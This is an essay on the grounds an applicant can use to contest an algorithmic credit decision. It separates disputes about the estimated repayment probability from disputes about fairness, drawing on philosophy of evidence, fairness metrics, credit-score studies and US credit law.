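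This pattern alone doesn't make the rule unfair. Suppose the two groups differed instead in whether they had missed payments last year, with repayment rates unchanged. The lender would again refuse 750 good payers, all from one group, but fewer people would object, because most of those applicants had some control over the fact that counted against them. The applicant from South needs a reason why people like her shouldn't bear these mistakes. Her reason is stronger if most residents of South belong to an ethnic minority, or if they repay less often because of earlier discrimination.

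Ignoring postcode could harm some South residents too, because another 250 of them would get loans and then default, which could leave them worse off than a refusal.

### When more evidence means more mistakes

In the two districts, adding postcode increases the expected number of factually wrong decisions from 350 to 850. Yet the principle of total evidence seems to favour using postcode, since it is true and relevant information. Freiesleben and colleagues support this principle with a theorem that adding features never increases the expected number of factually wrong decisions.

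Their proof wrongly treats the lender's rule as the one that makes the fewest mistakes. If an applicant repays with probability p, approving her is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing her is a mistake with probability p. A lender who wanted to make the fewest mistakes would therefore approve everyone whose p is above 0.5. A lender with a threshold of 0.80 refuses people in South even though three in four of those refusals are mistakes.

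The theorem therefore holds in general for the number of mistakes only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the threshold were 0.5 and only 40% of applicants from South would repay. Without postcodes, the lender would approve everyone, because the average chance of repayment would be 0.65, and make 700 mistakes. If it used postcodes, it would refuse applicants from South and make 500. At any other threshold, there are possible cases like the original example, where the extra information moves a group across the threshold and adds mistakes.

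A version that weights the mistakes by their cost holds at every threshold. If τ is the threshold, the quantity that more evidence can't be expected to increase is

τ × (wrong approvals) + (1 − τ) × (wrong refusals)

At 0.80 the weights are 0.80 and 0.20, so a wrong approval counts four times as much as a wrong refusal. In units of the lender's money, the mistakes cost 4 × 100 + 750 = 1,150 with postcode and 4 × 350 = 1,400 without it, so using postcode adds 250 to the profit.

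These weights count only the lender's losses. If each wrongful refusal also caused the applicant a loss of more than a third of a unit, the combined loss would be lower without using postcode (ignoring borrowers' losses from default). Both calculations use the same repayment rates, so we can't choose between them by gathering better evidence about who repays.

### What to believe and what to do

Hellman (2020) gives a general explanation of this gap in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. What we should believe depends on the evidence, but what we should do also depends on how bad it would be to act on a mistaken belief.

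One of her examples is a woman called Leslie, who found a live bat in her house when her daughter was a baby. The paediatrician thought it very unlikely that the baby had rabies but recommended treatment anyway, because rabies is fatal unless treatment starts soon after exposure. The doctor could reasonably believe the baby was healthy and still treat her. In another example, a juror is 75% confident that John punched Bill. She should vote to acquit John in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. If Bill sues for damages, she should find John liable on the same evidence and with the same confidence, because the two possible mistakes are then about equally bad.

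Lending works the same way. The lender believes that an applicant from South has a 0.75 chance of repaying. She contests the decision on epistemic grounds if she challenges that belief, and on ethical grounds if she challenges the refusal or the rule behind it. She could know everything about her chance of repaying and still not know which facts the lender should use or whose losses should determine the threshold. And showing that it is unfair to act on the 0.75 figure would not show that the figure is wrong.

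### Measures of fairness that conflict

Hellman applies the distinction to COMPAS, a tool that many US states use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. The news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that owned the tool, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. As Hellman describes it, Northpointe started with the score and asked whether people who received it reoffended, while ProPublica started with whether people reoffended and asked how the tool had scored them.

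Northpointe's measure is predictive parity, and ProPublica's is error rate balance. In lending, predictive parity means that approved applicants are equally likely to repay in every group. Error rate balance means that applicants who would repay are equally likely to be refused in every group, and that applicants who would default are equally likely to be approved in every group.

A lender usually can't achieve both. Let b be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those good payers whom the lender approves, and v the share of approved applicants who repay. The share of the group's defaulters who get a loan must then be

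f = t × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v

Suppose a better model lets the lender approve 80% of good payers in both districts, and 95% of the people it approves in each district repay. By the formula, the lender approves 38% of people who will default in North, about three times the 13% it approves in South. It could equalise these figures only by making t or v differ between the districts. Hellman cites proofs of this conflict by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. The conflict disappears if the two groups have the same repayment rate or the model makes no mistakes.

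Hellman thinks predictive parity matters mainly for belief, because it lets someone rely on a score without knowing which group a person belongs to. She imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. That difference alone doesn't tell us whether the exam is unfair to men. We also need to know whether it tends to mark them too high, too low, or equally often in both directions.

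If the balance between the two kinds of mistake differs across groups, Hellman takes this as a reason to suspect unfairness, since the data may be biased or the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice. But she doesn't conclude that unequal error rates are always unfair. In the postcode example, the lender's mistakes are all wrong approvals in North and all wrong refusals in South. On her view, that calls for an investigation but doesn't decide its outcome.

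Some philosophers give error rates less weight. Brian Hedden argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate every popular statistical test of fairness except a form of calibration. In his example, one room has ten people whose coins are known to land heads 90% of the time and ten whose coins are known to land heads 10% of the time. In a second room, the figures are 60% and 40%. We predict heads for every coin that favours heads. On average, ten coins land tails in each room, and we wrongly predict heads for one of them in the first room and four in the second. The error rates are very different, but we used the best possible information about every coin and treated nobody unfairly.

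Robert Long argues that equal false positive rates don't measure fairness at all. One reason to distrust such rates is that they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose 1,000 very safe applicants, 990 of whom would repay, move to South, and the lender identifies and approves them all. The share of South's good payers whom it refuses falls from 100% to 43%, even though it still refuses the same 750 good payers as before.

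These arguments are convincing objections to defining fairness by error rates, but they are less useful for defending a lender's use of postcode. Nobody in Hedden's rooms loses a loan because of a prediction, and nobody is in a particular room because of past discrimination. An applicant from South can agree that the lender predicted as well as possible and still object to how it used the prediction.

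### Real credit scores

US credit scores show a similar conflict. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records for more than 25 million people to census and tax data. It examined VantageScore 4.0, a common score that estimates whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell that far behind within four years, compared with 47% of white people. By this test, the score is too favourable to Black borrowers on average.

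Credit bureaus can't use race in their scores. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if they included the predictive information in race, the gap between Black and white people's scores would grow from about 100 points to about 130. The scores would be more accurate on average, but bureaus would be scoring people by race, and Black applicants would find it harder to borrow.

The result reverses when we compare only people who pay their bills. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an article about the same research, compares 25-year-olds with spotless payment records before and after they were scored. The Black consumers' scores averaged more than 30 points lower than the white consumers'. A young Black woman who has never missed a payment, and never will, can therefore complain that people like her get lower scores than equally reliable white people. Her complaint holds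 even though the score overestimates Black borrowers as a group.

Researchers disagree about the first of these results. The company behind VantageScore found no racial bias of this kind when it used postcodes to estimate race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced its finding and attribute the difference mainly to the use of estimates, whereas their own data record each person's race. They also note that the economists Blattner and Nelson found no such bias among mortgage applicants. The 61% figure covers late payments on any account. Young adults most often fall behind on bills such as phone and electricity, so the figure does not estimate how many would default on a new loan.

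A score can also be less informative about one group without being too high or too low for it on average. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used credit records for 50 million US consumers, linked to data on property and lenders. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For mortgage applicants from minority groups or with low incomes, the AUC was 7% to 9% lower than for other applicants. To include rejected applicants, the study checked whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

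The main cause was the data. Many of these applicants had "thin" files, with few loans or only a few years of history. Thin files and other differences in credit records explained about half of the gap in accuracy, and training a separate model for each group barely reduced it. This is a problem for Hellman's proposal to let a model use race to decide how much weight to give other facts. She suggests, for example, that unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people. Using race this way could make some tools both fairer and more accurate, but it can't add missing credit history to a thin file.

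Better information about individuals might help more. Suppose the lender in the two-district example finds out which applicants in South have always paid their rent on time. Of the 500 who have, 85% would repay the loan, compared with 65% of the other 500. The lender can now approve the first 500, which raises its total profit by 125 units to 625. It refuses 325 good payers in South instead of 750, and its total mistakes fall from 850 to 500. Unlike postcode, which only distinguished South from North, rent records distinguish people within South. They make the lender's beliefs more accurate and ease the complaint about fairness, although all the wrongful refusals are still in South.

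In Blattner and Nelson's model of mortgage lenders' decisions, making scores equally precise for all groups reduces differences in approval rates by up to half. For minority applicants, nearly half of the extra approvals go to people who had been refused even though lending to them would have been efficient. These figures come from a simulation that holds other features of the market constant, so they are a better guide to the size of the problem than to the results of a reform.

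Improving a model without improving its data can have the opposite effect. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models that didn't use sensitive characteristics directly on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The study compared approval rates using a disparate-impact ratio, which divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the other group's, so 1 means equal rates. It defined the disadvantaged group by ethnicity and economic status together.

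| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model (logistic regression) | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network was more accurate than the simple model and more unequal. Under the simple model, the approval rate among people who would repay was already 16.5 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group. In adversarial debiasing, developers train a model to predict defaults while making it hard for a second model to work out people's group from the predictions. Another method, reweighing, gives some past cases more influence during training. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011.

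Alcarva concludes that the conflict between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. That seems right for this lender, but AUC measures how well a model ranks people across all thresholds, and a lender uses only one. A small fall in AUC could cost the lender a little or a lot, depending on which applicants near that threshold the model now ranks differently. The lender would need to compare profits to find out how much the fairer model cost.

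### The Apple Card inquiry

A gap between two people's results may also have a cause other than discrimination by the lender. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns, and she had the higher credit score, according to Banking Dive, a trade news site. Hansson said that even if nobody had intended to discriminate, the result was discriminatory. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his terms and his wife's.

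The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. The department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a statistical analysis of nearly 400,000 applicants in New York. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. The bank could also explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department, and those decisions appeared consistent with its credit policy.

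Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records. One spouse might be named on the mortgage, or have several credit cards while the other had only one. This explains how a bank could offer a husband and wife very different credit limits without considering their sex.

It doesn't answer every ethical complaint. If husbands are more often named on mortgages, a lender that treats equal records equally will still tend to give wives lower limits. A woman could object to the weight the lender gives those records, though she would need to show that it had a reasonable alternative. The department warned that its findings didn't mean that access to credit was equal, and called for stronger laws on credit scoring and discrimination.

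An individual complaint could also succeed where the general accusation failed. Within days of the complaints, Goldman Sachs reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. Perhaps it had given too little weight to the couples' shared resources, which would be an epistemic ground for contesting the original limits. It may also have wanted to end the bad publicity, so the increases don't prove that those limits were mistaken. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, including a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms. The bank dropped that rule.

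### When one fact supports both grounds

Although the grounds are distinct, Ana can sometimes use the same fact for both. The best example is the existence of another model as accurate as the lender's.

Suppose the lender tests two models on 2,000 applicants, half of them women. Both models earn the same profit, and each refuses 400 people. Model A refuses 260 women and 140 men, and model B refuses 200 of each. The lender uses model A, which refuses Ana, but model B would approve her.

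Ana can argue on epistemic grounds that the models' overall performance gives the lender no reason to trust A's answer about her over B's. She can argue on ethical grounds that the lender could have refused 60 fewer women by using B, without losing any money. A model like B is called a less discriminatory alternative, and its existence deprives the lender of its usual defence that a fairer rule would cost too much. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that values such as fairness can guide the choice between models when the evidence can't.

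Each argument still requires evidence that the other doesn't. The epistemic argument requires Ana to know what other models predict about her, and one rival model's approval is only weak evidence that her refusal was a mistake. The ethical argument requires her to know how the models treat women and men in general. If model B also refused her, she could still object that the lender had chosen a needlessly unequal model, but she couldn't say that she was denied the loan because of that choice. A third model that approved her but refused 260 women would support her epistemic argument but not her ethical one.

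A lender that searches through hundreds of models may also find one that looks fairer only because of chance differences in the test data. Both Ana and the lender should want to see model B's results on new applicants before relying on it. The adjusted models in Alcarva's study raise a harder question because they were slightly less accurate than the best model available. To persuade a lender to adopt one, Ana would have to argue that the gain in fairness justified the loss of accuracy.

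## Can a challenge on the evidence avoid ethical judgement?

Suppose Ana drops every complaint about fairness and argues only that the lender has misjudged her chance of repaying. Some philosophers think her argument still depends on ethics, because judgements about harm and injustice help determine what counts as good evidence, or as enough of it. If they are right, her epistemic ground for contesting the decision is partly ethical.

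### The threshold already weighs harms

The oldest argument of this kind comes from the philosophy of science, where Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can accept a hypothesis without making a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so somebody has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of error we accept in such cases inductive risk.

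The lender accepts such a risk when it sets its threshold, which Freiesleben and colleagues describe as ultimately an ethical decision. Ana's lender got 0.80 by counting only its own gains and losses. Suppose it also counted a harm of h units to every applicant it refused who would have repaid. It should then approve an applicant whenever

5p − 4 > −hp

which makes the threshold 4 / (5 + h). If h is zero, the threshold is 0.80. If h is about 0.71, the threshold falls to 0.70, and Ana gets her loan with a score of 0.74. The lender would still expect to lose 0.30 units on her, but it would accept that loss to avoid an expected harm to her of about 0.53.

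With the same file and the same model, refusing her is correct on the evidence at a threshold of 0.80 but wrong at 0.70. Calling a refusal "correct on the evidence" therefore already involves a judgement about whose losses matter.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. For example, a test might make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the tester doesn't need to know which use is planned. Lending seems to divide in the same way, with the model producing the 0.74 and the lender choosing the 0.80.

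Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who reports a probability of 0.74 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.74, which could also be a harmful mistake. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson reports that Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence isn't an act of acceptance, while critics object that real scientists don't reason in such an ideal way. Johnson allows that a computer might come closer to the ideal, but points out that this defence would apply to few actual systems, since most go on to classify people.

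Ana doesn't need to settle this, because her challenge doesn't require a threshold that is free of values. A council sets a speed limit by weighing safety against journey times, but a driver who disputes a speeding ticket can challenge the camera's reading without discussing whether the limit is sensible. Similarly, Ana can argue that her true probability is 0.88, which is above the lender's threshold, without endorsing that threshold.

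### Values inside the probability

The reply to Rudner assumes that the lender's values enter only at the threshold. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that inductive risk arises earlier, when researchers choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

One of Douglas's examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any exposure, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the exposed and unexposed groups counts as an effect. A stricter standard raises fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. People who later use the findings may never learn of this choice, so they can't weigh the errors for themselves. Douglas argues that values can affect how much uncertainty we tolerate but can't count as evidence. The cost of banning a chemical, for example,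 is no reason to believe that it is safe.

Ana's lender made similar choices before it calculated any probability, such as what counts as repaying. Suppose that 74 of every 100 people with her features make every payment within 90 days of the due date, and another nine take longer but eventually pay everything. Ana scores 0.74 if the lender predicts payment within 90 days and 0.83 if it predicts eventual full payment. Both figures are accurate, and the choice between them depends on how much late payment matters and to whom.

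Training can also build the costs of mistakes into the score. A Prindle Institute article on the work of Karaca, who studies inductive risk in machine learning, explains that developers can treat all errors alike or give some more weight than others, and that the choice of weights is a moral judgement left to the developer. Suppose the lender's developers count each default in the training data four times. With enough data, the model's output for someone with a repayment probability of p would be roughly

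p / (p + 4(1 − p))

Ana's weighted score is 0.42. The lender would then approve anyone above 0.50, which is the same rule as before because a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.50 on the new scale. Ana is still refused, but her score now looks like a prediction that she will probably default, which nobody believes. To dispute the estimate, she would first have to find out about the weights and reverse their effect. It is possible to judge the probability separately from the threshold, but a lender can make that very hard for an applicant.

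Johnson goes further, arguing that we can't cleanly separate epistemic values, such as simplicity, from social ones. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, recounts one of Johnson's examples, a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Women ended up taking doses that were too high. Treating men's bodies as the standard was simpler, but this simplicity reflected a social order that favoured men.

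Sterkenburg thinks this argument is too hasty, because developers often have epistemic reasons for what they build. In 1989, researchers designing a network to read handwritten digits built in the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, because this is generally true of shapes. Other choices had practical reasons. For example, the researchers chose their measure of error partly because their training method needed one with a smooth slope. Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that algorithms are free of values. No learning method does well in every possible situation, and turning good epistemic reasons into a working program always involves some choices that those reasons don't settle.

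The sleeping drug example seems to support Sterkenburg's view more than Johnson's. Social values may explain why nobody checked women's metabolism separately, but measurements of women could show that the assumption was false, regardless of anyone's values. Similarly, Ana can prove that a model underestimates women without proving why its developers failed to notice.

### Do moral stakes raise the standard for belief?

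Moral encroachment, as Basu puts it, is the view that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. This goes beyond the point about thresholds. A lender might weigh the harm to Ana when it decides how to use an estimate, but on this view the harm also affects whether the lender is justified in holding certain beliefs about her.

Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, describes several cases that motivate moral encroachment. In one, a consultant visits a firm where almost every female employee is an administrative assistant, sees a woman in the corridor and concludes that she is one. In another, a waiter called Spencer has read that Black diners tip less on average, and correctly predicts that a Black diner called Jamal will leave a low tip. Defenders of moral encroachment hold that both beliefs wrong the people they are about, and are therefore unjustified even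 though equally strong evidence would justify a harmless belief.

They disagree about how this works. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder emphasise the harm of being wrong, which grows when many people make the same mistake about the same group. Sarah Moss and Renee Bolinger focus on possibilities the believer ought to rule out first, such as Jamal being a generous tipper.

This may not apply to Ana's lender, which gives her a 0.74 chance of repaying rather than believing outright that she will default. Some philosophers in this debate assume that moral considerations affect only outright beliefs, in which case the lender's estimate is unaffected. Others, including Moss, think such considerations can also affect degrees of confidence. If so, the lender might be unjustified in using Ana's sex to arrive at 0.74, even though 74 in 100 women with her finances do repay.

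The opposing view, evidentialism, is that justification depends on the evidence alone. Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), a podcast episode about Gardiner's paper, summarises the evidentialist reply that racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence doesn't support them or because the believer has reasoned badly about statistics, not because they are immoral.

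Spencer may have made a statistical mistake of this kind. Suppose that four in five diners in a group tip 18% and the rest leave nothing. The group's average tip is then 14.4%, but anyone who predicts that a particular member will tip less than 18% will be wrong four times out of five. The woman who mistook John Hope Franklin for an attendant also overlooked better evidence.

This reply doesn't cover every case, because some offensive inferences are statistically sound. The lender that scored Ana at 0.74 and a man with the same finances at 0.83 made no error in its reasoning. Endre Begby, who also criticises the idea that morality changes what the evidence supports, has argued that people can rationally arrive at prejudiced beliefs if the evidence around them is skewed. Evidentialists therefore need to find the wrong in something other than the reasoning, such as how the lender treats Ana.

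That seems the better description of her case. If we called the 0.74 unjustified because using it is unfair, we would need another word to say that the evidence supports it. Ana would need that word too, because she can't work out what a fairer rule would cost the lender without using the same repayment rates.

### Is a statistic evidence about Ana?

A different worry concerns the type of evidence an algorithm provides. In a standard example from legal philosophy, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and there is no other evidence of who took part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict him on that basis. Most would convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time, even though he may then be less likely to be guilty.

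One explanation, from Judith Jarvis Thomson, is that the evidence must have a suitable causal connection to the fact it is supposed to prove. David Enoch and two co-authors discuss whether the evidence is sensitive to the truth. If the prisoner were innocent, the eyewitness would probably not have accused him, but 99 of the 100 prisoners would still be guilty.

The philosopher Sune Holm extends this to algorithms that allocate loans and other benefits. His argument has three steps:

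1. If a lender should lend to people who will repay, then repayment is what makes someone merit a loan.
2. Somebody who decides what a person merits needs a justified belief that she has the relevant property, and a high probability isn't enough.
3. Purely statistical evidence can't justify such a belief, so an organisation that has nothing else shouldn't decide on that basis.

For the second step, Holm draws on Lara Buchak's account of blame. If we are 90% sure that Jane stole a bicycle, we first settle whether she did it and, if so, blame her according to how bad the theft was. We don't blame her 90% as much as a proven thief. Holm thinks allocating a benefit works the same way.

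The main objection is that getting more decisions right matters more than having better reasons for belief. Enoch and his co-authors ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. One convicts only on evidence that meets philosophers' standards, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. They think we would choose the second. A borrower could reason the same way. If one lender's algorithm refuses 10 of every 100 applicants who would repay, and another lender's interviews refuse 20, an applicant who would repay has reason to prefer the algorithm.

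Holm answers that accuracy isn't the only thing that makes a procedure legitimate, but concedes that accuracy can outweigh the defect in the evidence. In one of Holm's examples, a country has too few eye specialists, so clinics use an algorithm to decide which diabetic patients should see one. Holm finds it hard to accept that the clinics should stop using it. The argument therefore gives a reason against relying on statistics alone, but doesn't rule it out.

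It is also weaker for lending than for criminal trials. An eyewitness can see a crime, but nobody can see in advance whether Ana will repay a loan. Suppose she will default because her employer will unexpectedly close next year. Her payslips and her interview with a loan officer would look the same today if the employer were going to survive. If evidence has to be sensitive to the facts in the way an eyewitness's testimony is, most of what human lenders rely on also fails.

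The argument also would not get Ana her loan. Unlike a defendant, who is acquitted when the evidence is inadequate, she would be refused. On Holm's principle, a lender should approve only applicants it justifiably believes will repay, so a lender with only statistical evidence should approve nobody. Moral encroachment has a similar problem when it leads the lender to suspend judgement, since the applicant still gets no loan. At most, Ana could demand that the lender look for another kind of evidence about her before it decides.

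The lender could also deny that it is judging what she deserves, since it refuses her even though it thinks she will probably repay. Holm distinguishes between settling what the world is like and betting on it, and lending looks very much like betting. Whether an organisation may treat people's access to credit as a series of bets is an ethical question.

### When injustice shaped the data

A model learns from records of the past. Past injustice can make those records false, or it can change the events they record.

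Johnson discusses the first problem in tools that predict reoffending. Nobody can observe every crime, so developers use rearrests, which reflect police bias against Black people. A model can predict rearrest very well but be wrong about who will commit another crime, and testing it against more arrest records won't reveal the error.

Payment records could be wrong in a similar way. Suppose that when customers complain about a billing mistake, the lender's staff delete the resulting missed payment for men more often than for women. Of 100 women with Ana's features, 78 repaid, but the lender recorded only 74 of them as repaying. The model learned 0.74 from these records and fits them perfectly. An auditor who compared the records with bank statements could find the four women whose repayment was not recorded. Ana would then have an epistemic complaint, because the lender wants to predict repayment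 but its model predicts what the staff record.

But 0.78 is still below the threshold. Suppose also that employers underpay women like Ana, and that 82 of the 100 would have repaid if they had earned a fair wage. No auditor can find the four extra repayments, because the women didn't have the money to make them. A model that gives Ana 0.78 is accurate about the world as it is, so to get a loan she needs an ethical ground, Hellman's argument about compounding injustice.

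Johnson describes the lender's dilemma in general terms. A program that uses the patterns left by oppression will perpetuate them, while one that abandons them will make poor predictions about society today. Developers have to choose between these problems, and they can't use accuracy to decide which matters more.

Basu would resist treating the second problem as purely ethical. In a passage that Gardiner quotes, Basu argues that if the best evidence about someone results from an unjust and racist policy, we still need to look for more. This is good advice when more evidence could show that a person doesn't fit the pattern, as Ana's new contract might. But a thorough investigation might instead confirm that she is underpaid and short of money. The injustice would then remain even though the lender had all the evidence it could reasonably want.

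The same prejudice can cause both problems at once. A woman whose employer underpays her may miss more payments, and the lender's staff may also be slower to forgive the ones she disputes. She can't tell from her score how much each cause lowered it, so she may need to inspect the lender's records before she knows which complaint to make.

### Reliable systems and justified actions

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that doctors can be justified in believing the output of a reliable black-box algorithm, even though they can't inspect its workings. They didn't claim that this justifies acting on the output. A doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer and still need moral reasons for giving chemotherapy. Carissa Véliz and three co-authors accepted this distinction in general, but replied that epistemic and moral considerations aren't always easy to separate in medicine.

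Durán later wrote with Giorgia Pozzi about a case intended to show how closely epistemic and ethical questions are connected. A system diagnoses a patient with melanoma, a skin cancer, and recommends chemotherapy. Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which doctors may treat with a blood transfusion, but this patient's values rule out transfusions. Pozzi and Durán argue that these values should change how we assess the system's recommendation and explanation, as well as what the doctor does next. A system that cannot take them into account reduces the patient to a source of data and excludes her from a decision about her own body.

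They are surely right that the recommendation should change. But they accept that the doctor can still justifiably believe chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically, though not the best for this patient overall. Her values change which treatment is best for her overall, but not which is best biologically or how likely she is to have melanoma. The case is a good reason to involve patients in choosing what a system should aim for, but a weaker reason to think that a diagnosis depends on anyone's values.

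When a system gives only its final answer, people can't tell what to dispute. A patient who sees only the word "chemotherapy" doesn't know whether to dispute the diagnosis or the assumptions about what she would accept. Ana has the same problem if the lender tells her only that it has refused her, and not that she scored 0.74 against a threshold of 0.80.

Separating the two questions also does little good if nobody asks the second. Pozzi and Durán describe American systems that score patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors can't see how the systems calculate a score but feel pressure to follow it. Johnson cites evidence that risk scores also sway judges' rulings. If the people using a model treat its probability as the decision, the developer has a poor defence in saying that the model only supplies a probability and leaves the ethical decision to them.

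### What each position means for the two grounds

Most of these positions leave room for two grounds, but they draw the boundary in different places.

| Position | Epistemic ground | Ethical ground |
|---|---|---|
| Values enter only at the threshold | Ana can dispute her probability while taking the threshold as given. | She can dispute the threshold. |
| Values also shape the target, data and training | She must take those choices as given too, or show that they fail on the lender's own terms. | She can dispute any of them. |
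| Moral encroachment | It can include the moral stakes of an opinion about her, so it overlaps with the ethical ground. | It remains separate where the lender's opinion is justified but its action is unfair. |
| Evidentialism | It depends on the evidence alone. | It has to cover everything wrong with using a well-supported prediction. |
| Statistics alone can't justify a judgement of merit | She can object to the type of evidence even if the estimate is accurate. | She can argue that people deserve more than a bet. |
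| More correct decisions matter most | She has to show that different evidence or a different method would be more accurate. | It is a separate complaint about how the lender uses its predictions. |
| Injustice shaped the data | It covers records that misstate what happened. | It covers true outcomes that injustice caused. |

Only moral encroachment might merge the epistemic and ethical grounds, and even then Ana would need different proof for different parts of her case. She could show that the lender needed better evidence by describing what a refusal does to women who have long had trouble getting credit, but she would need a count of repayments to show that 84 in 100 of them repay.

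## Which grounds does credit law recognise?

American law roughly separates epistemic from ethical grounds, though credit statutes don't use those words. One federal statute deals with false information in credit files, and another deals with discrimination. European law covers both, but its newest rules mostly give applicants procedures, such as an explanation or a review by a person, without specifying what would make a refusal wrong.

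### Errors in the file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) lets Americans dispute the accuracy or completeness of any item in their credit file. The bureau must investigate for free, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds wrong or can't verify. It must also pass the dispute to the company that supplied the item, known as the furnisher, which must investigate too. The ground for such a dispute is epistemic, because Ana has to show that the default belongs to her namesake, and it makes no difference whether anyone treated her unfairly.

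Her right covers only the items in the file. If those are accurate, she has nothing to dispute under the Act, even if the scoring model rates everyone like her too low. The Act doesn't let her dispute the refusal either. A lender that refuses her because of a credit report must tell her that the bureau didn't make the decision and can't explain it.

A little-known rule in Regulation B goes slightly further. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. Under the rule, a lender that considers credit history must also consider, if the applicant asks, any information tending to show that this history doesn't accurately reflect her creditworthiness. A record of a shop tab that she always paid on time would qualify. Ana's new employment contract might not, because it concerns her future income rather than whether her past record is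 misleading. The lender only has to consider the information and may still refuse the applicant.

### Does a legal mistake count?

Suppose the default in Ana's file really is hers, but a court has since ruled that she never owed the money. The entry is wrong for a legal reason, and American courts disagree about whether the FCRA covers such errors, since bureaus and furnishers aren't equipped to decide lawsuits.

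The FTC argued in a brief to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the Act doesn't distinguish between legal and factual disputes, and that excusing furnishers from investigating legal disputes would leave more errors in people's files. In *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* (2024), the court declined to limit the Act to factual errors, but the consumers lost because their alleged errors weren't "objectively and readily verifiable".

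Other courts have adopted that test. The Fourth Circuit held in 2025 that an error can be legal, factual or both, provided it is objectively and readily verifiable, according to the National Law Review. In July 2026, the Tenth Circuit reversed a jury's $500,000 award for emotional distress in *Ward v. National Credit Systems*, where a company had failed to investigate Ward's dispute properly. Thompson Hine's *Tenth Circuit Clarifies Actionable Inaccuracy Standard Under FCRA* explains that the alleged error depended on whether Ward was telling the truth, which the company couldn't verify objectively. The law firm McGuireWoods concludes from the case that an uncorroborated claim of identity theft isn't enough, and that judges rather than juries decide whether an error is verifiable.

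Ward therefore lost on what was essentially a question of fact. Under this test, whether a clerk could confirm an error from documents matters more than whether the error is legal or factual.

The Seventh Circuit seems stricter about legal errors. Orrick's *Seventh Circuit affirms dismissal of FCRA claim over reported mortgage debt* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report listed a mortgage balance of $145,952 even though it also showed that her bankruptcy had been discharged. The court ruled against her in July because she hadn't alleged a factual inaccuracy. Orrick (2026) also reports another 2026 case, in which the Third Circuit acknowledged a "split of authority". A man admitted he owed a debt but objected to a report that it was "in collections", because a state court had dismissed the collector's lawsuit. He lost too, because the court didn't think the entry would mislead a reasonable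 reader.

Ana's namesake problem should pass either test, because documents can prove it. She would have more trouble claiming that a former partner had opened the account without her knowledge if she had no documents to support this. Courts may also disagree about what counts as verifiable. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, represents a couple whose bank reported their loan as fully paid, then refunded the payment to the car dealership and reported them as in default. A trial court held that they hadn't alleged a verifiable error, and they have appealed.

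All these disputes concern the epistemic ground. A person who argues that she doesn't legally owe a debt is still arguing that her file is wrong, not that it would be unfair to hold a real default against her.

### Discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) dates from 1974 and originally covered only sex and marital status. It now also prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights.

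Accuracy is no defence if a lender scores people by sex. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't allow a scoring system to use any protected characteristic except age as a variable. If Ana scores 0.74 and a man with the same finances scores 0.83 because the system uses sex, the lender has broken the law even if both figures are correct. A lender may use age if its scoring system is statistically sound and doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them, so whether it may treat people differently by age depends partly on how good its evidence is.

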